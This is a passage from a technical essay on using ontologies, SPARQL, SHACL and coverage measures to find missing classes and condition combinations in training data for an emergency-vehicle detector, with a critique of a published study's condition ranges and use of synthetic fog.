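        ?box a/rdfs:subClassOf* :EMSVehicle . }
```

The path starts at the box, goes to its class, and follows zero or more "subclass of" links upwards. The result is 4: images 1, 2 and 6 match through `:Ambulance`, and image 3 matches without following any "subclass of" links. If the developer writes `+` (one or more) instead of `*`, the query misses image 3.

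A path query can count a box twice when the box has two labels that both match the queried class. For example, if two labellers worked on the same box and one chose `:Ambulance` and the other `:EMSVehicle`, a query for EMS vehicles would match the box once for each label. Using `DISTINCT` in every count avoids this. A class with two parents that are both EMS vehicles doesn't cause double counting, because W3C defines `*` to find each connected pair once, however many routes connect them.

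### Making the missing class appear

Running one query per class is tedious, and GROUP BY seems to offer a shortcut. It sorts the matches into groups and counts each group:

```
SELECT ?class (COUNT(DISTINCT ?image) AS ?images)
WHERE { ?image :hasPart ?box .
        ?box a ?class . }
GROUP BY ?class
```

| Class | Images |
|---|---|
| :Ambulance | 3 |
| :EMSVehicle | 1 |
| :FireEngine | 2 |
| :FireTruck | 1 |
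| :PoliceVehicle | 5 |
| :Haze | 2 |
| :Night | 3 |

The table has no row for tow trucks, not even one with a count of zero, because the database forms groups only from matches.

The remedy is to take the list of classes from the ontology and only then look for images:

```
SELECT ?class (COUNT(DISTINCT ?image) AS ?images)
              (COUNT(DISTINCT ?box) AS ?vehicles)
WHERE {
  ?class rdfs:subClassOf :EmergencyVehicle .
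  OPTIONAL { ?image :hasPart ?box .
             ?box a/rdfs:subClassOf* ?class . }
}
GROUP BY ?class
```

| Class | Images | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| :EMSVehicle | 4 | 5 |
| :FireVehicle | 3 | 4 |
| :PoliceVehicle | 5 | 7 |
| :TowTruck | 0 | 0 |

The first line of the pattern finds the four categories in the ontology. OPTIONAL then attaches any matching images and boxes, and keeps the category even if there are none. For tow trucks, it leaves `?image` and `?box` empty, and COUNT ignores empty values. The image counts add up to 12 because images 5 and 6 each contain two categories and are counted twice.

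Changing the count to `COUNT(*)` makes the result wrong. `COUNT(*)` counts rows, including the one OPTIONAL keeps for tow trucks, so it returns 1 even though the set has no tow trucks.

Developers who only want the names of the missing classes can use FILTER NOT EXISTS, which removes every candidate that has a match:

```
SELECT ?class
WHERE {
  ?class rdfs:subClassOf+ :EmergencyVehicle .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
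    ?image :hasPart/a/rdfs:subClassOf* ?class . }
}
```

This returns `:TowTruck` and `:OrganAmbulance`. The set has ambulances but none that carry organs for transplant, and the query finds this gap because the `+` extends the search to every level of the hierarchy. Without the `+`, the query checks only the four main categories and returns only `:TowTruck`. The developers have to choose how far down the hierarchy to check, because the query doesn't show whether organ ambulances matter to the detector.

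The filter also works in the opposite direction, to find labels that the ontology doesn't contain:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?class
WHERE {
  ?image :hasPart/a ?class .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?class rdfs:subClassOf ?parent . }
}
```

The query returns nothing on the ten images. If a labeller had typed `Towtruck`, it would return that name, and the developers would know that the zero for tow trucks came from a misspelling. Running this query first is sensible.

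### Minimum counts and combinations

A class with two images is not missing, but it may be too rare to learn from. HAVING filters groups by their totals. With the following line at the end of the OPTIONAL query, the database returns only the categories with fewer than four images:

```
HAVING (COUNT(DISTINCT ?image) < 4)
```

The result has two rows, `:FireVehicle` with 3 images and `:TowTruck` with 0. If the minimum were four vehicles instead of four images, fire vehicles would pass, because image 4 shows two fire engines. If developers add the HAVING line to the earlier query that grouped only the data, tow trucks don't appear in the result, because HAVING only tests groups that exist and the data has no tow truck group.

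The minimum can differ between classes, and a query can read each class's minimum from the graph, just as it could read the intended shares that Vonderhaar and colleagues store in their ontology. If the ontology contained triples like "tow truck, minimum images, 4", developers could add a triple of that form to the query's pattern with the variable `?min` in place of the number, list `?min` after GROUP BY, and compare each count with it. They could then change a target without editing any query.

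Separate totals for classes and conditions can conceal a gap too. The invented set has fire vehicles and it has haze, so both would pass a check for at least one image. To find out whether they occur together, the query needs every pair:

```
SELECT ?class ?condition (COUNT(DISTINCT ?image) AS ?images)
WHERE {
  ?class rdfs:subClassOf :EmergencyVehicle .
  ?condition rdfs:subClassOf :Condition .
  OPTIONAL {
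    ?image :hasPart/a/rdfs:subClassOf* ?class .
    ?image :hasPart/a/rdfs:subClassOf* ?condition . }
}
GROUP BY ?class ?condition
```

The first two lines have no variable in common, so the database combines each of the four categories with both conditions. The eight counts, arranged as a grid, are:

| Class | Haze | Night |
|---|---|---|
| :EMSVehicle | 1 | 1 |
| :FireVehicle | 0 | 1 |
| :PoliceVehicle | 1 | 2 |
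| :TowTruck | 0 | 0 |

No image shows a fire vehicle in haze. DISTINCT is needed here too. Without it, the count for police vehicles at night would be 4 instead of 2, because image 8 matches once for each of its three cars.

Vonderhaar and colleagues recommend that every class appear with every type of distortion, but they report separate counts for classes and conditions. Their labels would support counting each class under haze or darkness, because these conditions affect the whole image. Occlusion is harder to count because it can affect only one vehicle in an image. If a lorry hides half of a police car while an ambulance stands in full view, a label on the whole image does not record which vehicle is hidden, so the count would wrongly include a partly hidden ambulance. For conditions like this, the triple should attach to the vehicle's bounding box.

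### The tow truck in an open world

All these queries treat the graph as complete, so if there is no triple about a tow truck, they treat the tow truck as absent. Software that reasons with ontologies usually does not make this assumption. The standard ontology language, W3C's Web Ontology Language (OWL), is designed for drawing conclusions from incomplete data. Oudshoorn, Ortiz and Šimkus (2025) explain in *SHACL validation in the presence of ontologies* that OWL makes the open-world assumption, under which the data describe only part of the domain and anything unstated may still be true.

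Suppose a developer expresses the requirement in OWL itself, by stating that every training set contains at least one tow truck, and then runs a reasoner on the ten images. The reasoner won't report a contradiction, because the statement and the data are consistent if the set contains a tow truck that nobody has recorded. It treats the statement as a fact rather than as a test of the data, so it infers that the set does contain one.

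Such a conclusion can even make a later count wrong. Oudshoorn and colleagues discuss an ontology in which every pet owner has a pet, and data that list John as a pet owner with a hamster. One common way of completing the data still gives John a second, unnamed pet. A rule that all his pets must be hamsters then fails, because nothing identifies the new one as a hamster. They argue for adding as little as possible, which would leave John with just his hamster. But the data contain no tow truck, so even the smallest completion has to add one, and a query on the completed graph may count it. Before counting, developers should therefore limit automatic inference to conclusions about things already in the data, such as that an ambulance is an EMS vehicle.

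OWL is also unsuited to counting because it doesn't assume that different names refer to different things. Unless someone states that the three police cars in image 8 are different, they could all be the same car. A developer could close the world manually by stating that the ten images are the whole set, that all the boxes are distinct and that none of them contains a tow truck. But the developer would have to do the check before writing the last statement.

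The closed reading is reasonable for a training set, but it depends on two claims. The first is that the graph includes every image, which is easy to check against the folder of files. The second is that the labels mention everything relevant in each image, which is true only if the labellers looked for tow trucks and marked every one they saw. If they did not, a count of zero means only that no tow trucks were labelled.

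### A minimum as a pass-or-fail rule

Developers who change a data set every week may prefer a pass-or-fail rule to a table that someone has to read. They can write such rules in the Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL), a W3C Recommendation since 2017. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026) is a draft of the next version. Unlike OWL, SHACL makes the closed-world assumption. A SHACL rule is called a shape, and a program called a validator tests a graph against it.

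Most shapes apply to each member of a class. *Rewrite Once, Validate Anywhere* (Oudshoorn, Gorczyca and Arndt, 2026) gives the example of a rule that every person must have at least one name. *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (Beer, Klochko and d'Aquin, 2026) uses a similar rule for a graph of machine-learning models in materials science, where every pretraining run must have at least one data set listed. The graph listed none for one model, AlchemBERT, so the validator reported a violation. A language model then found the data set in the source documents and added the missing triple, and the graph satisfied the rule.

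That rule worked because the pretraining run was already in the graph. A shape for tow trucks has to work when there are none, so it needs a different target:

```
:TowTruckMinimum a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetNode :TowTruck ;
  sh:property [
    sh:path ( [ sh:inversePath rdf:type ]
              [ sh:inversePath :hasPart ] ) ;
    sh:minCount 4 ;
    sh:message "Fewer than 4 images show a tow truck." ] .
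```

The validator starts at the class `:TowTruck` and follows two relations backwards, first to the boxes of that type and then to the images that contain them. It collects the images as a set, so an image with two tow trucks counts once. It finds no tow trucks in the ten images and reports that the data do not conform. The report lists `:TowTruck` as the point of failure and includes the message from the last line. A rule for fire vehicles would need an extra step at the start of the path to include the subclasses.

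The alternative, `sh:targetClass :TowTruck`, misses an absent class, as grouping the data alone does. It applies the rule to every tow truck in the graph, so if there are none, the validator has nothing to test and the data pass. A node named with `sh:targetNode`, however, need not occur in the data (W3C, 2026).

Developers can also assign a severity to a shape, so that a missing class counts as a violation and a shortage of hazy images only as a warning. To check combinations such as tow trucks in haze, they can embed a SPARQL query in the shape. *TIO-SHACL* (2026), a set of rules for ontologies from the telecommunications industry, uses embedded queries for checks that are awkward to express otherwise, such as whether a function has the right number of arguments.

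Inference can also cause trouble here, because a SHACL validator must handle subclasses but need not support other kinds of inference. For example, a second team might contribute images and write `:shows` where the first wrote `:hasPart`, with the ontology declaring `:shows` to be a narrower version of `:hasPart`. A basic validator will miss all the second team's tow trucks and may fail a data set that has plenty. Oudshoorn and colleagues offer a tool that rewrites the shapes instead of the data, replacing a relation with a list of its alternatives. The new shapes then work in any standard validator and with every later version of the data. However, the method does not support counts of two or more over a relation that has narrower ones, so to require at least four images, developers would have to write the alternatives into the path themselves.

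Beer and colleagues' repair step would be dangerous for a training set. In their case, the model had a data set and only the record was incomplete, so adding a triple made the graph more accurate. If a language model responded to the tow-truck violation by adding four triples, the rule would pass but the detector would still have no pictures to learn from.

### When a table is enough

None of these counts requires a graph. Suppose an SQL database has a table `labels`, with one row for each box, and a table `required`, with one row for each class in the specification:

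```
SELECT r.class, COUNT(DISTINCT l.image)
FROM required r
LEFT JOIN labels l ON l.class = r.class
GROUP BY r.class;
```

The left join has the same effect as OPTIONAL in SPARQL, so the query returns tow trucks with a count of zero. In both languages, a query on `labels` alone omits them. In a spreadsheet, a developer can type the six categories into a column and put a COUNTIF formula beside each.

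A spreadsheet would have been enough for the emergency-vehicle study. If it had a row for each of the 504 images and a column for each of the 30 labels, the column totals would give every count that Vonderhaar and colleagues report, and a pivot table would add counts for combinations of labels. The study's tow-truck query matches one exact class and does not use the ontology's hierarchy. The ontology was still useful for deciding which labels to include.

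In SQL, a foreign key restricts a column to values from another table, so the database rejects the invalid label `Towtruck` on entry. A graph database will normally accept it, and the developers have to remember to run a query or a SHACL rule to find it.

A graph becomes more convenient as the hierarchy deepens. The ten-image example has four levels from `:EmergencyVehicle` down to `:FireEngine`, and the path `a/rdfs:subClassOf*` matches any number of levels. A recursive SQL query can do the same, but it needs several more lines and a table of parents. A graph also stores the ontology and the labels in one format, so adding classes from a source such as KBpedia requires no new tables.

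The other good reason is merging data sets. If a second supplier labels tow trucks as "wreckers", a common American term, developers can add the triple "wrecker, subclass of, tow truck", and every query that uses the path will count both. Hernández, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *An Ontology for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, apply the idea to materials science by describing 20 papers in one vocabulary, including the methods, training data and accuracy of the models in each. Questions that span the papers, such as which method reaches a given accuracy on a class of materials, then take a single SPARQL query instead of a manual literature search. All nine of their test questions returned results. They did not compare the graph with a relational database holding the same facts, and much of the benefit probably comes from the common vocabulary, which SQL tables could also use.

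A team with one data set, a flat list of classes and nobody who knows SPARQL would gain little from converting its labels to triples. A manufacturer that buys images from several suppliers and revises its ontology after every incident would gain more, because it can add a class or a synonym as a triple and rerun the old queries unchanged.

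## Conditions, and how finely to divide them

A class is something the detector has to identify, such as a tow truck. A condition is a circumstance in which it has to do so, such as fog, darkness or a partly blocked view. Some things could be either, depending on how the car must respond. If a car must give way to ambulances only when their lights are flashing, the detector has to report the lights, so "ambulance with flashing lights" should be a separate class. If the car treats all ambulances alike, flashing lights are a condition, and the training set needs ambulances with and without them.

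A query can count the pictures of tow trucks because a picture either shows one or doesn't. Fog, darkness and blur come in degrees, so developers have to divide them into ranges before a query can count the pictures in each. The result of the check depends partly on where they put the boundaries.

### Conditions of the scene and of the image

Night, rain and fog are conditions of the scene, while poor focus, low resolution and heavy compression are conditions of the image that a better camera on the same street would avoid. Developers can usually take the scene conditions from the operational design domain, but they need to know the camera and the software that processes its pictures to identify the image conditions.

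*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) divides the causes further, into the environment, the sensor and its optics, image processing, and image transfer. It records the visible effect separately, because different causes can produce similar effects. Poor focus, movement during the exposure and smoothing by the camera's software all produce blur. But blur from poor focus varies with an object's distance, blur from movement depends on speed and shutter time, and smoothing is often uniform across the picture. A detector that works with one kind of blur may fail with another.

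One condition can also bring others with it. At night, a camera typically keeps its shutter open for longer, which adds motion blur, and drivers switch on their headlights. Darkening a daytime photograph with software adds neither the blur nor the headlights.

### The ranges in the emergency-vehicle study

Vonderhaar and colleagues put scene and image conditions together in their image-quality ontology and divided blur into four kinds: defocus, Gaussian (which they attribute to air turbulence), haze and motion. The table gives the ranges and the number of images in each for the full 504-image data set.

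| Condition | Ranges | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | none; 1–40%; 40–60%; 60–80% | 307; 107; 42; 48 |
| Illumination | night (below 1,000 lux); dim day (1,000–11,000); bright day (above 11,000) | 54; 121; 329 |
| Defocus blur | none; 1–15 pixels; 15–30 pixels | 435; 63; 6 |
| Gaussian blur | same as defocus | 482; 16; 6 |
| Haze blur | same as defocus | 484; 11; 9 |
| Motion blur | same as defocus | 468; 30; 6 |
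| Contrast (relative luminance) | 0–0.5; 0.5–1 | 54; 450 |
| Resolution (pixels) | 32×32 to 64×64; up to 256×256; up to 512×512 | 1; 3; 499 |

The set passed the team's check, so a single image was evidently enough for the lowest resolution range. The three resolution counts add up to 503, which suggests that one image has no resolution label.

The ranges have gaps and overlaps. A tow truck that is 85% hidden has no label, although a car may well encounter one behind a lorry. Two labels apply if the truck is exactly 40% hidden. Most modern car cameras produce images larger than 512 by 512 pixels, so most of their images would be above the top size range.

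Some of these problems come from the sources. The occlusion ranges are from a study of how well a neural network recognises partly hidden objects, which is close to the purpose. The resolution ranges are from *Impact of Image Resolution on Deep Learning Performance in Endoscopy Image Classification* (Thambawita, Strümke and colleagues, 2021). That study uses pictures of the digestive tract and starts from the observation that medical researchers often shrink their images to save computing resources. From a resolution adequate for finding a lesion that fills much of the frame, developers can infer little about the resolution needed to recognise an ambulance 80 metres away.

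For illumination, the team cites two studies of light exposure, one of preschool children's time indoors and outdoors and one of hats, sunglasses and the prevention of short-sightedness. Light-exposure research usually separates indoors from outdoors at 1,000 lux, according to *Analysis of human visual experience data*, which adds that the threshold has critics. *Photobiomodulation Therapy* describes measurements in Singapore in which outdoor light commonly exceeded 1,000 lux even in the shade or under a hat. *Optical and Visual Diet in Myopia* gives typical indoor light as 100 to 500 lux, so the ontology's definition would classify most offices as night even at noon.

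The mistake probably did little harm in the experiment, because photographs from Google Images don't come with lux readings and the team labelled night scenes by eye. But a second team that used a light meter would label a well-lit tunnel "night". The ontology also has two ranges for daylight and only one for night, so a floodlit accident scene falls in the same range as an unlit country lane.

All four blurs use ranges from one study of linear motion blur. Pixels are a sensible unit for motion blur because they measure how far a point smears across the image, though the effect depends on the image's size. A 15-pixel smear is 3% of the width of a 512-pixel image but less than 1% of a 1,920-pixel one. Pixels make little sense for fog, which mainly makes distant objects fade and which engineers measure by visibility in metres. The unit for contrast, relative luminance, is also doubtful because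 it normally means brightness, and a blank, pale grey image has high luminance but no contrast.

### Where to cut a continuous quantity

Better sources would give better boundaries, but they wouldn't determine how many boundaries to use. Wiesbrock and Großmann illustrate this with people's height. Their ontology has four ranges: below 0.8 metres, 0.8 to 1.65, 1.65 to 1.8, and above 1.8. It could equally have five, by splitting the third range at 1.72, or more.

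If height is divided into four ranges, a toddler and many adult women fall in the same one, 0.8 to 1.65 metres. A training set with no small children could then pass the check if it included enough women 1.6 metres tall. Splitting that range at 1.2 metres would expose the gap. A further cut at 1.72 metres would probably be useless, because a detector that recognises people 1.70 metres tall is unlikely to miss those who are 1.74.

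Dividing a condition more finely also leaves fewer images in each range. If developers split the study's 107 images with low occlusion into four ranges, each would have about 27, and combining occlusion with other conditions would leave even fewer in each group. Labellers may also be unable to apply fine distinctions, since few people can tell by eye whether a fire engine is 35% or 45% hidden.

### The uniformity hypothesis

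Engineers who test conventional software follow the uniformity hypothesis when they divide each input into ranges. They choose the ranges so that a test's result doesn't depend on which value they pick from a range. Wiesbrock and Großmann give the example of a braking system, with speeds divided at 5, 30 and 80 km/h. Under the hypothesis, the system should either pass at both 35 and 72 km/h or fail at both, so testing one of these speeds is enough, even though the braking distances will differ by a factor of about four.

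This form of the rule is too strict for a detector. It may find one ambulance that is 20% hidden and miss another, for reasons nobody can identify. Wiesbrock and Großmann therefore apply the rule to the probability of failure. Let a cell be one range, or one combination of ranges when there are several conditions. For a cell *C*, the hypothesis is:

P(failure | *x*) = *p*<sub>C</sub> for every test case *x* in *C*

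Developers should keep dividing the conditions until they expect every case in a cell to have the same chance of failing. Individual results within a cell can still vary.

Suppose a detector misses 16 of 100 ambulances that are 1–40% occluded. If it misses 2 of the 50 that are less than 20% occluded and 14 of the other 50, the miss rates are 4% and 28%, and the range should be split at 20%. If it misses 7 and 9 instead, the rates are 14% and 18%, and the difference is too small to justify a split.

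Small samples can reveal large differences like this, but estimating rates precisely takes far more data. Wiesbrock and Großmann calculate that testing a claimed failure rate of 5%, give or take half a percentage point, takes at least 9,326 tests per cell, even when testers accept a 20% risk of each kind of wrong verdict. Running that many tests for each of hundreds of cells is impractical.

A detector's performance can vary widely within a single familiar condition, such as night. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 images of clear days and tested them on real bad weather. Mean average precision fell by at most 3% in fog, 16–24% in snow, 19–35% in rain and 50–63% at night. The drop at night differed greatly by class, at 22–34% for cars, 35–49% for people, 77–88% for buses and 73–91% for trucks.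 Average precision isn't a failure rate, but no single failure rate could describe night for all four classes.

The bad-weather images came from a different data set, with different streets and cameras, so weather may not explain the whole drop. The night images also included only 57 buses and 22 trucks. Still, every detector performed worst at night. On this evidence, the emergency-vehicle ontology is wrong to have two levels of haze but only one of night.

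### A rule that needs a trained model

The uniformity hypothesis is about a detector's failures, which can be measured only after the detector is trained. Wiesbrock and Großmann proposed it mainly for testing finished systems, where this isn't a problem. But the ontology check comes before training, so to choose the ranges for the training data, developers would need failure rates that they can't measure yet.

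Developers could take failure rates from an existing detector or train a small one as a pilot. This works for coarse decisions, such as whether to divide night, but the details may not carry over to another detector. In the tests by Mahin and colleagues, rain reduced average precision for trucks by 2% with one detector and by 39% with another. Failure rates also depend on the training data. Those detectors learned from 51 cars for every bus, which may partly explain why they did so badly on buses. If developers add buses at night, the rates will change, and the old boundaries may no longer separate easy cases from hard ones.

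Wiesbrock concedes that it is hardly possible to find the right level of refinement systematically with realistic resources, and recommends modelling as finely as possible. The shortage of images makes that difficult for a training set. It is more practical to start with coarse ranges based on physical reasoning and earlier detectors, keep the measured values where they exist, and move the boundaries once the first model's failures are known. If the label file records "35% hidden" and not just "low", moving a boundary requires only a new query instead of relabelling the images.

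### Whether added fog counts as fog

A query counts every image with the label "haze", whether the haze is natural or was added by software. Most of the blur and haze in the emergency-vehicle study is artificial, so its counts depend on treating artificial and natural conditions as equivalent.

Developers have good reasons to generate foggy images with software. *FogDrive* (2026), which presents a synthetic data set, points out that the density of real fog can't be controlled, and that real foggy images usually lack a clear image of the same scene for comparison. Roads also tend to be emptier in fog, so the images show fewer vehicles. Foggy Driving, one of the established collections of real foggy scenes, has just 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026).

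The better programs use a physical model called Koschmieder's law. For each pixel, the foggy image *I* is a mixture of the clear image *J* and the light of the fog *A*:

*I* = *J* · *t* + *A* · (1 − *t*), where *t* = e<sup>−βd</sup>

Here *d* is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. With β at 0.03 per metre, 55% of the light from an ambulance 20 metres away gets through the fog, but only 5% from one 100 metres away. The program therefore needs a known or estimated distance for every pixel. The fog filter in the emergency-vehicle study came from imgaug, a general image library, and draws a cloudy pattern over the picture without using distances.

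Even physically based fog may be a poor substitute for real fog in training. Mohamed and Huang (2026) added such fog to 270,000 training images and tested the detectors on 1,140 images of real fog in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*. Mean average precision was 0.065 for a detector trained on the clear originals, 0.063 for one trained with fog of a single density, and 0.059 for one trained with a mixture of densities. All three scores are very low, probably in part because the test images came from another region and another camera. But artificial fog equivalent to real fog should still have given some advantage.

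Training on about 800 images of real fog gave a score of 0.255 on the held-out real images. Training on synthetic fog before the real images raised the score slightly, to at most 0.267, and only after the researchers increased the learning rate tenfold. The best result came from an older fog simulator, although people in a separate comparison had judged Mohamed and Huang's own fog more realistic 93% of the time. Looking real to a person is therefore weak evidence that an image will be useful for training.

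On synthetic test images, mixing fog densities let Mohamed and Huang use a quarter less data for about the same score, and *FogDrive* also found that several densities worked better than one. On real fog, without further training, the mixture did slightly worse. Developers can therefore divide artificial fog into density ranges and fill every range without improving performance on the road.

The evidence is somewhat better for using synthetic conditions to compare finished models. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) took many models that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene and compared each one's score on 15 artificial corruptions with its score in real bad conditions. The correlation was 0.76 for the average over all corruptions and 0.87 for snow, but only 0.35 for fog and 0.27 for changed brightness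 against real night. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.68) than artificial fog did. The average is therefore useful for ranking models, but it doesn't show that each corruption reproduces the condition it is named after.

Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026), in *Failure or Drift?*, found a similar pattern in systems that work out a vehicle's path from video. Two systems ranked in the same order under synthetic rain and fog as on a real rainy drive and a real winter drive. For evening light, the order was reversed on the real drive. One real drive per condition is thin evidence, but the evening result agrees with the weak correlation for night.

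Their results also cast doubt on severity levels. As synthetic rain went from level 1 to level 5, one system's position error fell from 112 metres to 88. A higher level means a stronger setting in the program, which doesn't necessarily make the picture harder for the system. Levels from different programs aren't comparable either. Becker and colleagues show that the 1 to 5 levels of two filters, both called "Gaussian blur", don't match.

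Developers can at least tie the settings to real weather. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, requires its artificial rain and snow to stay between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real images on selected measures of appearance. This rules out absurd settings but doesn't establish that robustness to artificial weather carries over to real weather. Real images can also be ambiguous. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), a panel of AI models accepted only 92% of real snow pictures as showing snow, perhaps because light snowfall can look like clear weather.

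The simplest way to fix the check is to record where each condition came from. Developers can add a triple that marks the fog in an image as real or artificial, count the two separately and set a minimum for real fog. The full emergency-vehicle set has 20 hazy images, so it would fail a minimum of 20 real ones if any were artificial.

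## Completeness of classes and combinations

The full emergency-vehicle set contains 20 hazy images, and that total would be the same whether they showed all six categories of vehicle or only ambulances. Developers who call a data set complete need to specify what has to occur in it and which things have to occur together.

### Four levels of completeness

Suppose an ontology lists some classes and *k* condition factors, such as illumination, each with a few values, such as night. Let *n*(…) be the number of images that show everything named in the brackets, and let *m* be the smallest number the developers accept. "Complete" can then have at least four meanings, from weakest to strongest:

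1. Every class occurs: *n*(*c*) ≥ *m* for every class *c*.
2. Every class and every condition occurs: in addition, *n*(*v*) ≥ *m* for every value *v* of every factor.
3. Every class occurs under every condition: *n*(*c*, *v*) ≥ *m* for every permitted pair.
4. Every permitted combination occurs: *n*(*c*, *v*<sub>1</sub>, …, *v*<sub>k</sub>) ≥ *m* for every class with one value from each factor, except where the ontology rules the combination out.

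The gap between levels 2 and 3 has caused errors in practice. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) cites a classifier that was meant to distinguish huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow. Its training data included both animals and both settings, but no huskies in snow or wolves in towns.

Developers can also measure how close a set comes to a given level by calculating its coverage, the share of required items that have at least *m* images. Pairing each vehicle category with haze and with night gives eight pairs. Five of them occur in the ten invented images, so coverage is 62.5% for *m* = 1. For *m* = 2, coverage drops to 12.5% because only police vehicles at night have at least two images.

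There is no established value of *m* for detectors. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) mentions a statistical rule of thumb of about 30, and a recommendation from survey research of 20 to 50 people for each minor subgroup. These figures are for estimating a property of a subgroup, such as its average income. A detector may need far more examples to learn to recognise a tow truck from any angle.

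### Combinations of *t* factors

Software testers use a family of measures that links levels 2 and 4. They treat the class as one more factor and require every combination of values from any *t* factors. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in a paper with the same title as the 2024 slides, define the *t*-way coverage of a data set *D* as:

CC<sub>t</sub>(*D*) = |*D*<sub>t</sub>| / |*U*<sub>t</sub>|

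Here *U*<sub>t</sub> is the set of all permitted combinations of *t* values, *D*<sub>t</sub> is the set of those that occur in the data, and the vertical bars mean "number of". Full coverage with *t* = 1 is level 2. Full coverage with *t* = 2 includes level 3 and adds pairs of conditions, such as haze at night. When *t* equals the number of factors, full coverage is level 4. Developers can require a minimum count by including in *D*<sub>t</sub> only the combinations with at least *m* images.

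Testers usually choose a small *t*. According to *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), studies of real software have found that tests of combinations of two to four inputs can reveal more than 90% of failures. These tests can still miss a fault that requires a specific combination of five inputs. The 90% figure comes from conventional software and may not apply to detectors.

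### How the definitions differ

Vonderhaar and colleagues define domain completeness as the presence of every class in the right proportions. They treat image conditions separately, under robustness, but also require the data to include every level of every condition. Their check is therefore at level 2, with an added requirement on proportions.

Wiesbrock and Großmann call training data complete if it contains "every possible concept permitted by an ontology". They leave proportions out of completeness and treat representativeness as a separate requirement. It isn't entirely clear whether a concept here is a single value, such as "teenager", which would put the definition at level 2, or a whole combination, such as a teenager between 0.8 and 1.65 metres tall, which would put it at level 4. Level 4 seems more likely, because they describe the ontology as dividing the data into all permitted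 combinations.

In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) ask whether "suitable distributions and combinations of features are present" across the inputs a model may receive. A set of animal pictures in which each species appears only against its own typical background would fail this test. They distinguish completeness, which compares the data with the intended domain, from balance, which concerns only the data themselves.

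Ashmore and his co-authors also define a wider domain than the other two teams. A fly on the camera lens is part of normal operation, but a cracked lens belongs to a separate "failure domain", and deliberately deceptive images belong to an "adversarial domain". They want developers to consider completeness in all of these domains, and they describe measuring completeness over the operational domain as an open challenge. An ontology makes completeness measurable only by replacing the real domain with a finite list.

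Keeping proportions separate from completeness is clearer, because adding data affects them differently. Adding 500 ambulances to the full emergency-vehicle set can't remove any class or combination, so the set will still meet any minimum counts it met before, but it would fail a requirement for equal proportions.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), which follows guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, checks representativeness before the coverage of combinations. It argues that adding data to correct the proportions would invalidate an earlier check of combinations. But if that check only requires a minimum number of images for each combination, new images can't make a passed check fail, while images added to fill missing combinations do change the proportions. Whichever check comes first, developers should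 repeat the proportions check at the end.

### Attributes and relations

Jiang and Wang (2024), in *Dataset Constrution through Ontology-Based Data Requirements Analysis*, add a requirement that none of the four levels contains. Developers using their method begin by choosing the crucial entities in the ontology, such as traffic signs. The data must then meet two criteria:

- Attribute coverage: at least one data point for every combination of attribute values of the crucial entities and the entities directly related to them.
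- Relation coverage: at least one data point for every combination of a crucial entity, a related entity and a relation between them.

In their example of attribute coverage, a sign is circular or square and has one of two colours, and leaves are flourishing or withered, which gives eight combinations. For relation coverage, a tree, vehicle, pedestrian or traffic light can be under or behind a sign, which gives eight triples, such as "tree, behind, traffic sign".

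Attribute coverage is level 4 applied to a small neighbourhood of the ontology, so it stays manageable if the neighbourhood has few attributes. Relation coverage finds missing relations between objects. For example, a data set can contain tow trucks and police cars in all weathers but never a tow truck behind a police car, which is a common sight at an accident. For the relation "behind", the six emergency-vehicle categories would give 36 triples, and someone would have to label which vehicle is behind which. In Jiang and Wang's four comparisons, training sets that met their requirements gave slightly higher detection scores than sets of the same size that didn't.

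### 34,992 combinations and 504 images

Six of the eight condition factors in the emergency-vehicle ontology have three values each, contrast has two, and occlusion has four. With six classes, that gives 6 × 3<sup>6</sup> × 2 × 4 = 34,992 full combinations. The table shows how many items each requirement involves and the minimum number of images needed to satisfy it, assuming that every image shows one category of vehicle and developers can choose the conditions freely.

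| Requirement | Items | Fewest images |
|---|---|---|
| Every class | 6 | 6 |
| Every class and every condition value | 30 | 6 |
| Every class under every condition value | 144 | 24 |
| Every pair of values | 395 | at least 24 |
| Every combination of three values | 3,000 | at least 72 |
| Every full combination | 34,992 | 34,992 |

Of the 395 pairs, 144 combine a class with a condition and 251 combine two conditions. Each image has nine values, one per factor, and covers 36 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen images could cover all 395. Testers call such a set a covering array, which is a minimal set of cases that includes every *t*-way combination.

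Level 4 is out of reach. With one category per image, 504 images can cover at most 1.4% of the full combinations, and a minimum of 30 images for each would take more than a million. There are even more combinations if an image can show several categories. Wiesbrock asks whether each entity in an ontology occurs in the situation and, if so, in what form. On that approach, each of the six categories is a separate yes-or-no factor, so together they have 64 combinations instead of six, and the total rises to 373,248.

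Level 3 was well within the study's reach for *m* = 1, especially since the team could choose which vehicles to give artificial blur and haze. A minimum of 30 would have been too high, because the 24 combinations of class and occlusion alone would need 720 images.

Yet the "full" data set almost certainly falls short of level 3, which is roughly what Vonderhaar and colleagues recommend. Only one of its images is in the lowest resolution range, and only three are in the middle range. If each of these four images shows one category, at least eight of the 144 pairs are missing, and at least two categories appear only at high resolution. Heavy defocus, Gaussian and motion blur have six images each, enough for one per category, but six images of randomly chosen vehicles would include all six categories only about 1.5% of the time.

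The data set without tow trucks also has no images labelled as low resolution, which the team doesn't flag, so it fails level 2 for a condition as well as for a class. The two sets with tow trucks each have one low-resolution image, so the missing image was probably of a tow truck. If so, the other five categories had no low-resolution images in any of the three sets. Alternatively, the image may be there without its label, because most of the condition counts for this set add up to 492 instead of 504.

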